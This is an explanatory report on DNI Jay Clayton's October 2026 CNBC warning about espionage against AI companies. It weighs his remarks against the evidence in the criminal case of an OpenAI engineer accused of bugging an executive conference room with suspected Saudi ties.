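# Jay Clayton's October 2026 CNBC warning about foreign espionage and AI

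## Who is Jay Clayton, and what led up to the interview?

Jay Clayton is the United States Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president on intelligence. Since 4 October 2026 he has also chaired the White House task force on artificial intelligence. On 16 October he told the business channel CNBC that companies and the government "need to be wary" of espionage as AI advances. A week earlier, federal agents had arrested an engineer at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in the company's offices.

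Clayton had been a corporate lawyer, a financial regulator and a prosecutor. When he gave the interview, he was two and a half months into his first intelligence job, as Director of National Intelligence (DNI). How much weight his warning carries depends partly on what a DNI gets to see and how much of it he can act on.

### What the DNI controls

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then one person, the Director of Central Intelligence, had run the CIA, managed the other agencies and advised the president. The commission that investigated the attacks recommended splitting the job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024). The new director would oversee the whole intelligence community, now 18 organisations, without also running the CIA.

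The DNI therefore has broad access to intelligence but runs few operations. The U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence* section bars the DNI from leading the CIA or any other intelligence agency at the same time. Unless the president or another law directs otherwise, the DNI has access to all the national security intelligence that any federal agency collects. He also draws up the main intelligence budget, which is probably his strongest means of influencing the agencies. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for that budget for fiscal year 2024.

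The DNI's role in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping other people's spying, is policy. The Congressional Research Service says his legal powers include evaluating counterintelligence and insider-threat programmes. His office, ODNI, houses the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. According to ODNI's *Leadership* page, the center's director, George "Wes" Street, leads the national counterintelligence strategy and is Clayton's chief adviser on the subject.

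Neither man runs criminal cases. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, investigates suspected spies inside the United States, and the department prosecutes them. When Congress created the DNI, it required the president's guidelines on the director's authority to leave intact the legal responsibilities of department heads, including the Attorney General. So Clayton may know a lot about an espionage case, but he does not decide whom to charge. He also has a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, which limits what he can say about an open case on television.

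Clayton wants the office to stay out of operations. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he described it at his confirmation hearing on 15 July 2026 as "a board of directors role", and said it should coordinate the agencies, settle their disputes and otherwise remain "fairly lean". The office was already shrinking. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, had announced a plan to cut its staff by nearly half. She also folded three specialist centres into other parts of the office, including the one that brought together intelligence on cyber threats. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, urged Clayton to restore the three centres, he promised only to assess whether the work needed more resources or coordination.

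### Career and nomination

Clayton joined the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in 1995 and was a partner there from 2001 to 2017. He co-headed its corporate practice and set up its cybersecurity practice. From May 2017 to December 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. He then returned to private work, which included chairing the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

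In April 2025 President Trump made Jay Clayton interim US Attorney for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, and federal judges approved him for the permanent post that August. One of the cases he oversaw there was the drug trafficking indictment of Nicolás Maduro, the former leader of Venezuela, who denies the charges.

Gabbard announced in May 2026 that she would step down as DNI at the end of June. Trump first chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director. Members of both parties objected that Pulte had no intelligence experience. The law requires a nominee for the permanent post to have "extensive national security expertise". On 11 June Trump nominated Clayton, whom *What to know about Jay Clayton* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) described as the more conventional choice.

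Clayton benefited from the comparison with Pulte. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Clayton "a capable public servant" in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Jay Clayton* (2026) and criticized only Pulte for lacking experience. But Clayton had little experience in intelligence himself. Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's long-range assessments, told Ramirez Uribe that the Manhattan post gives its holder "some exposure to national security issues, but not that much". In a profile, the magazine Al Majalla called Clayton's lack of operational intelligence experience not disqualifying, but not reassuring either.

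His supporters pointed to his time as a prosecutor. Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, credited him with "deep experience" against a range of national security threats, PBS News reported. According to the biography published by ODNI, his own office, he oversaw espionage and terrorism cases in Manhattan, advised the intelligence agencies while at the SEC, and later testified to a House committee on the threat Beijing poses to US financial stability. The office has good reason to present his record favorably.

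The two sides largely agree on the facts. As a prosecutor, Clayton had handled espionage cases once investigators had gathered enough evidence for a court. An intelligence chief often has to judge a threat on much less evidence, which Clayton had not done before.

Senators spent much of Clayton's confirmation hearing on whether he would say that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and largely passed over the threats from Russia and China, according to The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026). The Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence (DNI) on 28 July by 51 votes to 47, on party lines, according to ABC News's *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). He took the oath on 3 August as the ninth DNI, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026).

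### Kinds of spying, and what a spy might want from an AI company

"Espionage" covers several activities, and a warning about it means different things depending on who is spying and what they are after.

State-sponsored espionage is the secret collection of information by or for a foreign government. In June 2025, for example, the FBI arrested two people in Oregon and Texas whom the Justice Department accused of acting as agents of the Chinese government. Prosecutors alleged that they had gathered intelligence on US Navy personnel and bases, tried to help recruit people from the armed forces, and helped arrange a "dead drop" payment, in which cash is left at a hidden spot for someone to collect.

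Commercial espionage is the secret taking of a company's confidential information to benefit a competitor. For example, a carmaker might pay a rival's engineer for unreleased battery designs. It is often hard to tell at first whether a government is behind the competitor. The victim knows that somebody took the designs, but finding out who ended up with them takes an investigation, which may fail.

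An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will misuse it, whoever benefits. In a well-documented case at Twitter, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in 2019 in *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* that the defendants had obtained private information from users' accounts and given it to Saudi officials. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* page records that one of the former employees was found guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government and acquitted on five of the fraud charges. The insider worked at a private company on behalf of a state, and the target was data about people the Saudi government regarded as critics. Security Magazine reported that John Bennett, the FBI agent in charge in San Francisco, said at the time that insiders were a critical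 threat to American businesses as well as to national security.

An AI company holds user data too, but it has other things worth stealing. The most obvious is its model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that make it work. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but the weights are stored in files that take almost none to copy. Someone who copied the weights of the model behind ChatGPT could run it on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't monitor its use or enforce its rules.

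Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models. For example, a company might discover that a certain mixture of training data, fed in a certain order, gives a better model for the same money. Such a secret may be short enough for an employee to remember or to explain in a meeting, so a hidden microphone could pick it up, unlike a set of weights. A thief who has only this knowledge still needs the chips and engineers to use it.

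Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might ask a rival's chatbot a million questions and train its own model on the answers. It doesn't need access to the rival's weights, and ordinary customer accounts may be enough. Developers also routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It is debatable whether distilling a competitor's model counts as "espionage", since the competitor sells the answers to the public.

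### September and October 2026

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, including today's chatbots, as when it talks of leading the world in super intelligence. In most writing about AI, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human. Trump prefers the term, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and his officials now address AI developers as "SI companies".

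Clayton spoke publicly about the subject before he had any formal responsibility for it. In September, as technology executives warned that AI was developing dangerously fast, he told CNBC that super intelligence was a "national security issue". He rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries were still developing the technology.

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, where several signed a voluntary accord on AI risks. On 4 October he announced that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research.

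DiMolfetta noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) that the appointment gave an intelligence chief a leading part in domestic technology and economic policy. It also gave Clayton two roles that are somewhat in tension. The DNI's job is to supply objective intelligence that is, by statute, "independent of political considerations", while the task force, according to Trump, exists to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". When Clayton warns about foreign spies, listeners cannot easily tell which role he is speaking in. Gold reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) that, two weeks after the announcement, Clayton was getting mostly positive reviews in Washington as chair.

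OpenAI's security team found the recording device in September, and the engineer was arrested on Friday 9 October (Dellinger, 2026, *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*). The FBI publicly announced the arrest on Tuesday 13 October (Leavy, 2026, *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*). The engineer first appeared in federal court the next day.

On Thursday 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Clayton appeared on CNBC's *Squawk Box* the following day, three days after the arrest became public.

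## What did Clayton say on CNBC?

Asked about AI companies, Clayton said that commercial and state-sponsored espionage was a reality and that private companies and the government "need to be wary" of it. He said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have "significant technical capability" and that the United States must "stay on the cutting edge". He said AI had "very good" uses as well as "nefarious" ones, and that it "amplifies" the cyber risks already facing the country's digital infrastructure. He added that work to harden that infrastructure was under way.

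This wording comes from other outlets' reports of the broadcast, not from a transcript. Most of the quoted phrases come from the fullest report, by Timothy Frudd of the Epoch Times. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a shorter account from a minor outlet, has a different emphasis. The quotations are good evidence of which subjects Clayton raised, but each is only a few words long, so they are weaker evidence of how he connected them.

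### Commercial and state-sponsored spies

Clayton mentioned commercial and state-sponsored espionage together, so he did not have to say which he thought had happened at OpenAI. His general point would hold whether the recording device there belonged to a foreign government, a rival company or an employee acting alone. It is also a modest claim, since spies targeted American technology firms long before chatbots existed and few people would dispute that they still do.

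According to EconoTimes, Clayton told CNBC that the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with US leadership in AI. This claim about motive implies a competitor, but the report does not name one. EconoTimes also reported that prosecutors had accused the engineer of intercepting conversations and had not charged him with espionage.

As far as the reports show, Clayton did not tell companies how to be "wary". The right precautions depend a good deal on who a company expects to spy on it. A company worried about a competitor may only need to search meeting rooms for microphones and enforce confidentiality agreements, because it can sue if it catches the competitor spying. A foreign intelligence service has little to fear from a lawsuit, can spend years on one target, and can pressure an employee whose relatives live in its country.

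The warning also covered the government, which was easy to miss amid the attention on OpenAI. Less than six weeks later, news emerged of a breach of a system belonging to the CIA and ODNI, Clayton's own office, according to *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The four countries

Clayton said that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which US intelligence agencies usually rank as the top state threats, have "significant technical capability". Intelligence analysts normally judge a country's capability separately from its intentions, and neither is evidence of a particular operation.

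It is also unclear whether the capability he meant was hacking, building AI, or both. The four countries differ a lot in these abilities. China has AI companies whose models compete with American ones, while North Korea is better known for hacking, much of it to steal money.

Saudi Arabia is not among the four countries Clayton listed, although the engineer in the OpenAI case is a Saudi national. Clayton was therefore probably describing the threat in general. A viewer who heard the list right after a question about AI companies could easily have taken it as a list of suspects.

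### Staying "on the cutting edge"

Clayton had already used the OpenAI case to argue for American leadership in AI. When the government announced the arrest on 13 October, he said in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that the "serious situation" showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". A prerogative is a special right, so he probably meant a priority or an imperative. He also praised President Trump for creating the Super Intelligence Force and said the intelligence community would protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats".

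Clayton was a little more careful on CNBC than in his written statement three days earlier. That statement mentioned only foreign threats, although it appeared in a press release about a man whom prosecutors had not accused of working for a foreign government. On CNBC he allowed for commercial espionage as well. He also spoke of staying on the cutting edge, which is a less demanding goal than winning a race, since several countries can be at the cutting edge at once.

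Both times he left out a step in the argument. Bugging an AI company suggests that whoever did it thinks the company's secrets are valuable. It does not obviously follow that the company's country should try to get further ahead, because whoever is ahead has the most to steal. Clayton may have meant that stolen secrets go out of date faster when their owner keeps improving, or that a country with better AI can defend itself better. The reports do not include an explanation from him.

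Commenting on the arrest in the same Department of Justice release, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American AI innovation "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Patel was talking about guarding the technology the country already has, whereas Clayton put winning the race first.

### AI and digital infrastructure

Clayton's remark about infrastructure concerned a different danger from theft. EconoTimes reported that he meant digital infrastructure tied to critical systems for public goods, national defence and global communications. An attacker would not need to steal anything from an AI company to disrupt such systems, and some attackers could use a model that anyone can download.

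The word "amplifies" suggests Clayton thinks AI makes familiar risks worse rather than creating a wholly new kind. For example, hackers have always looked for flaws in software, but with an AI model they can search much more code in the same time, and less skilled hackers can attempt more. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. This is probably the clearest case of the "very good" and "nefarious" uses he mentioned, because the same ability serves both.

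Hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack, for instance by repairing known flaws, replacing old equipment and limiting who can log in. Clayton said this was happening, but the reports do not cover who was doing it, how much they had done or which systems were still exposed. He returned to the subject in November, when he became acting cyber director after a series of technology outages. According to Stanciuc, he said "we're going to see more" outages.

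### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Clayton claimed that spies target AI companies, that America's adversaries use AI themselves, and that the remedy is for the United States to stay ahead. These three claims are easy to conflate in a headline or a short article. The short EconoTimes report, for example, moves from infrastructure to espionage to the AI race in its first three paragraphs.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A microphone in an AI company's conference room could help show that spies target such companies, but it has no bearing on whether Iran's hackers use chatbots. Those hackers could write fraudulent emails with an ordinary account on an American chatbot, without stealing anything. Someone could also accept that both things are happening and still think the best response is better security or an agreement between governments rather than a faster race.

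The claim about leadership also differs from the others because it is about policy. Intelligence agencies can investigate who is spying on AI companies and how foreign governments use AI, and their director can report what they find. The question of whether the United States should respond by trying to stay ahead fits more naturally with Clayton's role as chair of the task force.

The distinction matters because of a promise Clayton made before he took office. In written questions after his confirmation hearing, a senator asked whether his public statements on foreign threats to elections would rest on credible intelligence. Clayton, whose formal first name is Walter, replied that "my public statements will always reflect current IC [intelligence community] intelligence assessments", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter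 Clayton*. If he kept that promise on CNBC, his remarks about espionage and the four countries' capabilities had classified analysis behind them, which would be a reason to take them more seriously than a typical guest's opinion. But the reports do not record him citing any assessment, so the public cannot check.

Clayton regularly appeared on CNBC while he was still a prosecutor. In June he said on *Squawk Box* that everyone was asking whether one group was using mail-in voting, "honestly or dishonestly". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, asked him to identify the group that was using it dishonestly. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence document, Clayton answered that he had only said people were asking the question. The exchange is a reason not to read too much into a few words from one of his television appearances.

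### What he left out

As far as the reports show, Clayton did not say on CNBC how many AI companies foreign spies had targeted, how often they had succeeded or what they had taken, so viewers had to take the scale of the problem on trust. He named no espionage operation, and the only case the reports mention is the one at OpenAI. He may have had good reasons for leaving out these details, since the case was a week old, much of what he knows is classified, and a morning business programme is a poor place to present evidence.

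He also announced no new rules. Stan, citing Bloomberg's summary of a White House account, reported that officials had not discussed any new laws or regulations at the task force's first meeting, the day before the interview. Gold wrote that the task force was focusing on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. On CNBC, Clayton called the meeting "very good" and said it had built on September's voluntary accord with technology executives. He also described the three subcommittees it had set up, including one to work with private companies on critical infrastructure.

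The meeting's main outcome was a decision to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to Stan, the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (civilian and military), and the control of AI models. Espionage is not a listed topic, although the theft of AI models could reasonably come under cybersecurity. This suggests that spying was not central to the task force's plans that week, and that it came up on CNBC because of the arrest.

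### What he had said in July

Clayton had talked about AI as a security problem before the OpenAI case, but he had said less about spies. His prepared remarks for the Senate did not mention AI. In *Statement of Jay Clayton*, Clayton (2026) listed counterespionage as part of his work as a prosecutor in Manhattan. He also recalled confronting "Chinese influence and exploitation of our markets" as a financial regulator.

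When AI came up during senators' questioning, Clayton called it "a game changer" and "not only an opportunity but a threat", according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). "You better get your arms around it," he added. This is close to what he said in October about good and nefarious uses. He also named Russia, China and Iran among the country's main adversaries.

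His concrete example in July was past attempts to divert restricted computer chips to China. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that companies need to train and run AI models. Diverting them is smuggling rather than espionage, because the buyer gets illegal hardware but does not learn how an American company builds its models. Clayton wanted the intelligence agencies to work closely with the departments responsible for commerce and technology on such problems, IANS reported.

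Clayton's comments on China at the hearing were mostly about economics. He told senators that national security and economic security were "synonymous", and that adversaries look for economic as well as military ways to harm Americans. But *Trump intel pick to play 'helpful' role in agreeing economic strategy* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he also said the United States could still work with Beijing "on the world stage economically".

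His written answers came closer to the subject of the CNBC interview. He was reminded of his testimony about making sure adversaries did not benefit from American AI, and asked whether he would help pass a bill about intelligence on how adversaries use advanced AI models. The bill would require the agencies to share their analysis promptly with Congress and the relevant officials. Clayton did not commit to the bill, but he promised to work with the committee so that adversaries "cannot use advanced AI models" and other new technologies to undermine national security, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His answer addressed hostile uses of AI but did not mention theft from the companies that make it.

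The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, asked Clayton to agree that it was at least plausible that China, Russia and Iran were trying to inflame American arguments over building data centres, as press reports had described. Clayton replied that he was not yet confirmed and so did not know whether the agencies had any reporting on it, but he promised that they would monitor foreign propagandists. He was more cautious here than in October, when he had access to intelligence that the public could not see.

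### What was new

The interview contained little new information. Clayton had made much the same case for American leadership on CNBC in September, and other people had already warned about spies in more detail.

In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies about the copying of American AI models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused actors based mostly in China of distillation. He wrote that they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These details are much more useful to an AI company than advice to be wary, because the company could, for example, look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

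Then in July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that foreign spies were targeting American AI laboratories. They said US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. They were criticizing the agencies that Clayton was about to take over. In his CNBC interview, Clayton told companies and the government to be careful, but the reports do not show him addressing whether the intelligence community had done its own part well enough.

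The main change by October was Clayton's position. In July he was a nominee who could say he had not seen the intelligence. By the interview he had access to it and led the government's dealings with the companies he was warning. He could also point to a recent arrest, which made an old warning sound more urgent.

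## Does the OpenAI recording-device case show foreign espionage?

The public evidence so far does not show foreign espionage. Federal prosecutors have presented substantial evidence that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, secretly recorded the company's meetings. They have also documented his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to work on AI in the kingdom. They have not publicly connected the recordings to those contacts, for example with a message in which a Saudi official requests or receives a recording.

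Most of the details are still allegations. No jury has heard the case, the reports mention no admission by Alfozan, and the court's reported rulings are only about whether to jail him before trial.

### The device and the arrest

Alfozan is 35, has been a legal resident of the United States since 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the FBI affidavit behind his arrest. About six weeks before the device appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant OpenAI provides to staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and which hosted important meetings. He also allegedly typed, "How about external partners, where would those usually meet with."

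Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to the defendant's wife to design an audio recorder. The user asked for continuous recording, live listening and an encrypted memory card, then for a second and third unit. The complaint does not charge the wife.

OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September. According to the Department of Justice, it was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, and OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days that month. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's software, he was there for more than four hours. But OpenAI had no camera inside the room at the time, so the evidence that he planted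 the device is circumstantial.

The best-known image of the case is from 5 October, when a camera in the room filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Staff had found the device there five days earlier, although some local reports say the footage shows him planting it. The footage is still damaging, because an employee with no permission to use the room had little innocent reason to check behind its television.

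On the same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board of the same make. They removed the board. After collecting the bag the next day, he sent the company a list of items he said someone had stolen from the bag, including about $500 in cash, headphones and sunglasses. The list did not include the board. FBI agents arrested him three days later.

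OpenAI called the device advanced and said that its builder had designed it to escape detection, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of American news reports. But the hardware was an ordinary thumb-sized circuit board, of a kind that hobbyists use, with a microphone and a memory-card slot. The builder also worked on the software with a chatbot on his wife's account, and an intelligence service would probably not leave its agent to do that. These details are weak evidence that he was working alone, since a service might also prefer common parts that nobody can trace to it. The board's manufacturer is based in Shenzhen but sells worldwide, so its location is no sign of Chinese involvement.

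In October it was not publicly known whether the device had captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the memory card, but none of the files "could be recovered or decrypted", according to the affidavit. The company said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

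### What the charge covers

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, for using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The Act protects speech by people who reasonably expect that nobody is recording them, such as executives in a closed meeting room. Prosecutors must prove that he acted intentionally, but not that the recorder worked, why he acted, or for whom. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

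That made it a practical charge to bring quickly. By 9 October the FBI had a device it could not read, and the suspect had a plane ticket for the 12th. The choice of charge in October is therefore weak evidence of whether investigators suspected him of spying for a government.

Other federal offences would fit the word "espionage" better, but each requires proof that the Wiretap Act does not.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Role of a foreign government | Maximum prison term |
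|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | The defendant intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to pick up private speech without a participant's consent | None | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | None | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Beneficiary | 15 years |
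| Acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General | The defendant acted in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control | Director of the work | 10 years |

An engineer who took trade secrets to a state-owned company to help it could commit economic espionage even if no foreign government had asked him to. The foreign-agent offence requires direction or control by a foreign government, but the agent need not steal any secrets. People also use "unregistered foreign agent" for someone who breaks a separate registration law, which mostly covers lobbying and publicity. The older espionage statutes protect national defence information and would rarely cover a private company's product plans.

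Prosecutors may still add to the single count against Alfozan, as they did in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. A later indictment charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

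### The Saudi connection

On 18 October, two days after Clayton's interview, prosecutors described the Saudi connection in a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News, they wrote that he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The latest message they mentioned is from 5 October, the day the camera filmed him behind the television.

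The royal, whom prosecutors did not name, told Alfozan about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly tried to recruit him. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would stay until his stock vested, giving him full ownership of his shares.

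Alfozan also seems to have been preparing to move. Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, which listed finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. After his arrest, his wife and infant son left the country on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

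One would also expect much of this from an engineer about to take a well-connected job in his home country. Recruiting a rival's staff is legal, and the remark about his stock suggests he was thinking about his own money. The tickets are harder to explain as ordinary recruitment. They suggest that somebody in the Saudi government cared about the family after the arrest, though this could have been a favour to a citizen in trouble. They don't show that anybody in the government had directed him before the arrest.

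Prosecutors did not commit to a motive. They wrote in their memo that recording the meetings was criminal whether Alfozan wanted to improve his own business prospects, aid a foreign government or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They called the matter a national security concern and warned that the investigation might lead to "additional serious charges".

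At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court and ordered him held without bail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered in writing to cover his entire bond. Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and said it looked like "a blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bail gives a defendant a reason to return because he, or someone he cares about, loses money if he flees, so it would do little to hold Alfozan if a government was willing to pay any amount. Tse was ruling on the risk of flight, which did not require him to find that Alfozan was a spy.

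### The November filings

In mid-November Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, again asked the court to release him. His motion reportedly said prosecutors had admitted that they had "found no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. This quotation comes from Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. It is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account of how the defense described the prosecutors' admission. According to the same account, prosecutors replied that the motion seemed to assume, without support, that their investigation was complete.

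Prosecutors later described far more recording than they had in October. In a court filing reported on 23 November, they said Alfozan had dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, many containing possible trade secrets, according to Techkoll's summary of Bloomberg's report. The New York Times, cited in the same summary, reported that the meetings concerned customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, and that he had photographed a confidential term sheet for a deal with another company.

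Prosecutors also said Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox, an ordinary online storage service, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which he had sorted by date and content.

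If these allegations are accurate, the case against him is much stronger than it was in October, when the FBI had only an unreadable memory card. If he transcribed and sorted dozens of recordings, he probably had a use for them. The filing also makes the defence's reported claim about trade secrets harder to accept as it stands, though recordings that "may" contain trade secrets do not prove that he meant to steal them. The filing is much weaker evidence that he was a foreign agent. Uploading files to Dropbox takes them out of the company's control but does not show that anyone else received them, and federal prosecutors were still investigating what he had done with the recordings.

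Prosecutors stressed that Alfozan had recorded many meetings that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend". The Wiretap Act generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, so the federal charge would be much weaker if he had recorded only meetings he attended. He might then have broken company rules, and perhaps California's stricter recording law.

The subjects of the meetings hint at the motive. Customers, deal terms and a government briefing have more to do with OpenAI's business than with how to train a model, as does the question he allegedly asked about where external partners met. Such material would be more useful to an investor, a competitor or a government negotiating with OpenAI than to a laboratory trying to reproduce the company's models. But the press named only a few of the subjects, and prosecutors say people in the bugged room often discussed proprietary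 research too.

Focal News reported that prosecutors also alleged Alfozan had been in touch with representatives of the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. Those contacts would tie him more closely to the government than messages with a single royal. The phrase "affiliated with the Saudi government" in Moon's headline still goes further than the contacts described in these reports, since people who work in AI have many ordinary reasons to talk to a technology ministry.

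### Release, and the attempt to reverse it

On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objection. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 himself, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The friends' guarantee avoided the problem with the consulate's offer, because they would lose money if he fled. He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

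Asked about the espionage theory, Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and added that the government did not have one, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper also wrote that prosecutors had presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. That is too strong, because their memo described the messages and the tickets, and the Saudi consulate had offered to pay Alfozan's bail. But prosecutors lacked evidence that he had been spying for that government.

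Prosecutors don't have to present their full case at a bail hearing, and "right now" allows for evidence to appear later. They may also be withholding classified material or anything that would alert other suspects. But they wanted Alfozan in jail, and evidence that he was working for Saudi Arabia would have helped them a lot. They had had more than six weeks since his arrest to find some. The lack of such evidence in late November is a stronger sign that this wasn't foreign espionage than the narrow charge in October.

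The next day prosecutors moved to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia gave him "an incentive" to leave, and that he had as little reason to stay for his trial as when Tse first detained him, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer replied that he had followed every condition of his release and was not a flight risk. Such motions go to a district judge, who considers the question afresh. KQED and Focal News published before the hearing, which was due on the afternoon of 3 December, so neither reports a ruling, and it is unclear whether Alfozan remained free afterwards.

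### Saudi Arabia as an AI partner

Saudi Arabia was not among the four countries Clayton named on CNBC, and the Trump administration has treated it as a partner in AI. In May 2025 the kingdom launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, and the American chipmaker Nvidia agreed to supply it with an initial 18,000 advanced chips. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, and he raised a pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The US Commerce Department then authorised Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

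The Saudi government was already a US partner when it obtained data from an insider at Twitter, so partnership does not rule out spying. The chip deals could make stolen know-how more useful, because a country with thousands of advanced chips still needs people who know how to train a model on them. But Saudi Arabia can hire such people openly, and the royal's messages show an attempt to do so. A secret recording operation at OpenAI would put valuable chip deals at risk for information that Saudi Arabia might get through hiring.

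The partnership also makes the case hard to use as an argument for "winning" a race. If the worry is that American know-how will reach Saudi Arabia, the technology the United States agrees to share with the kingdom matters, as does anything an engineer might take there. Clayton's written statement about the arrest did not mention this.

### How well Clayton's reading holds up

Clayton told CNBC that the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with American AI. At the time, the public evidence of a Saudi connection was little more than Alfozan's nationality and his one-way ticket. Prosecutors filed their memo about the royal's messages two days later, though Clayton, as DNI, may have already known about the messages. The later filings make his interpretation more plausible than it first seemed.

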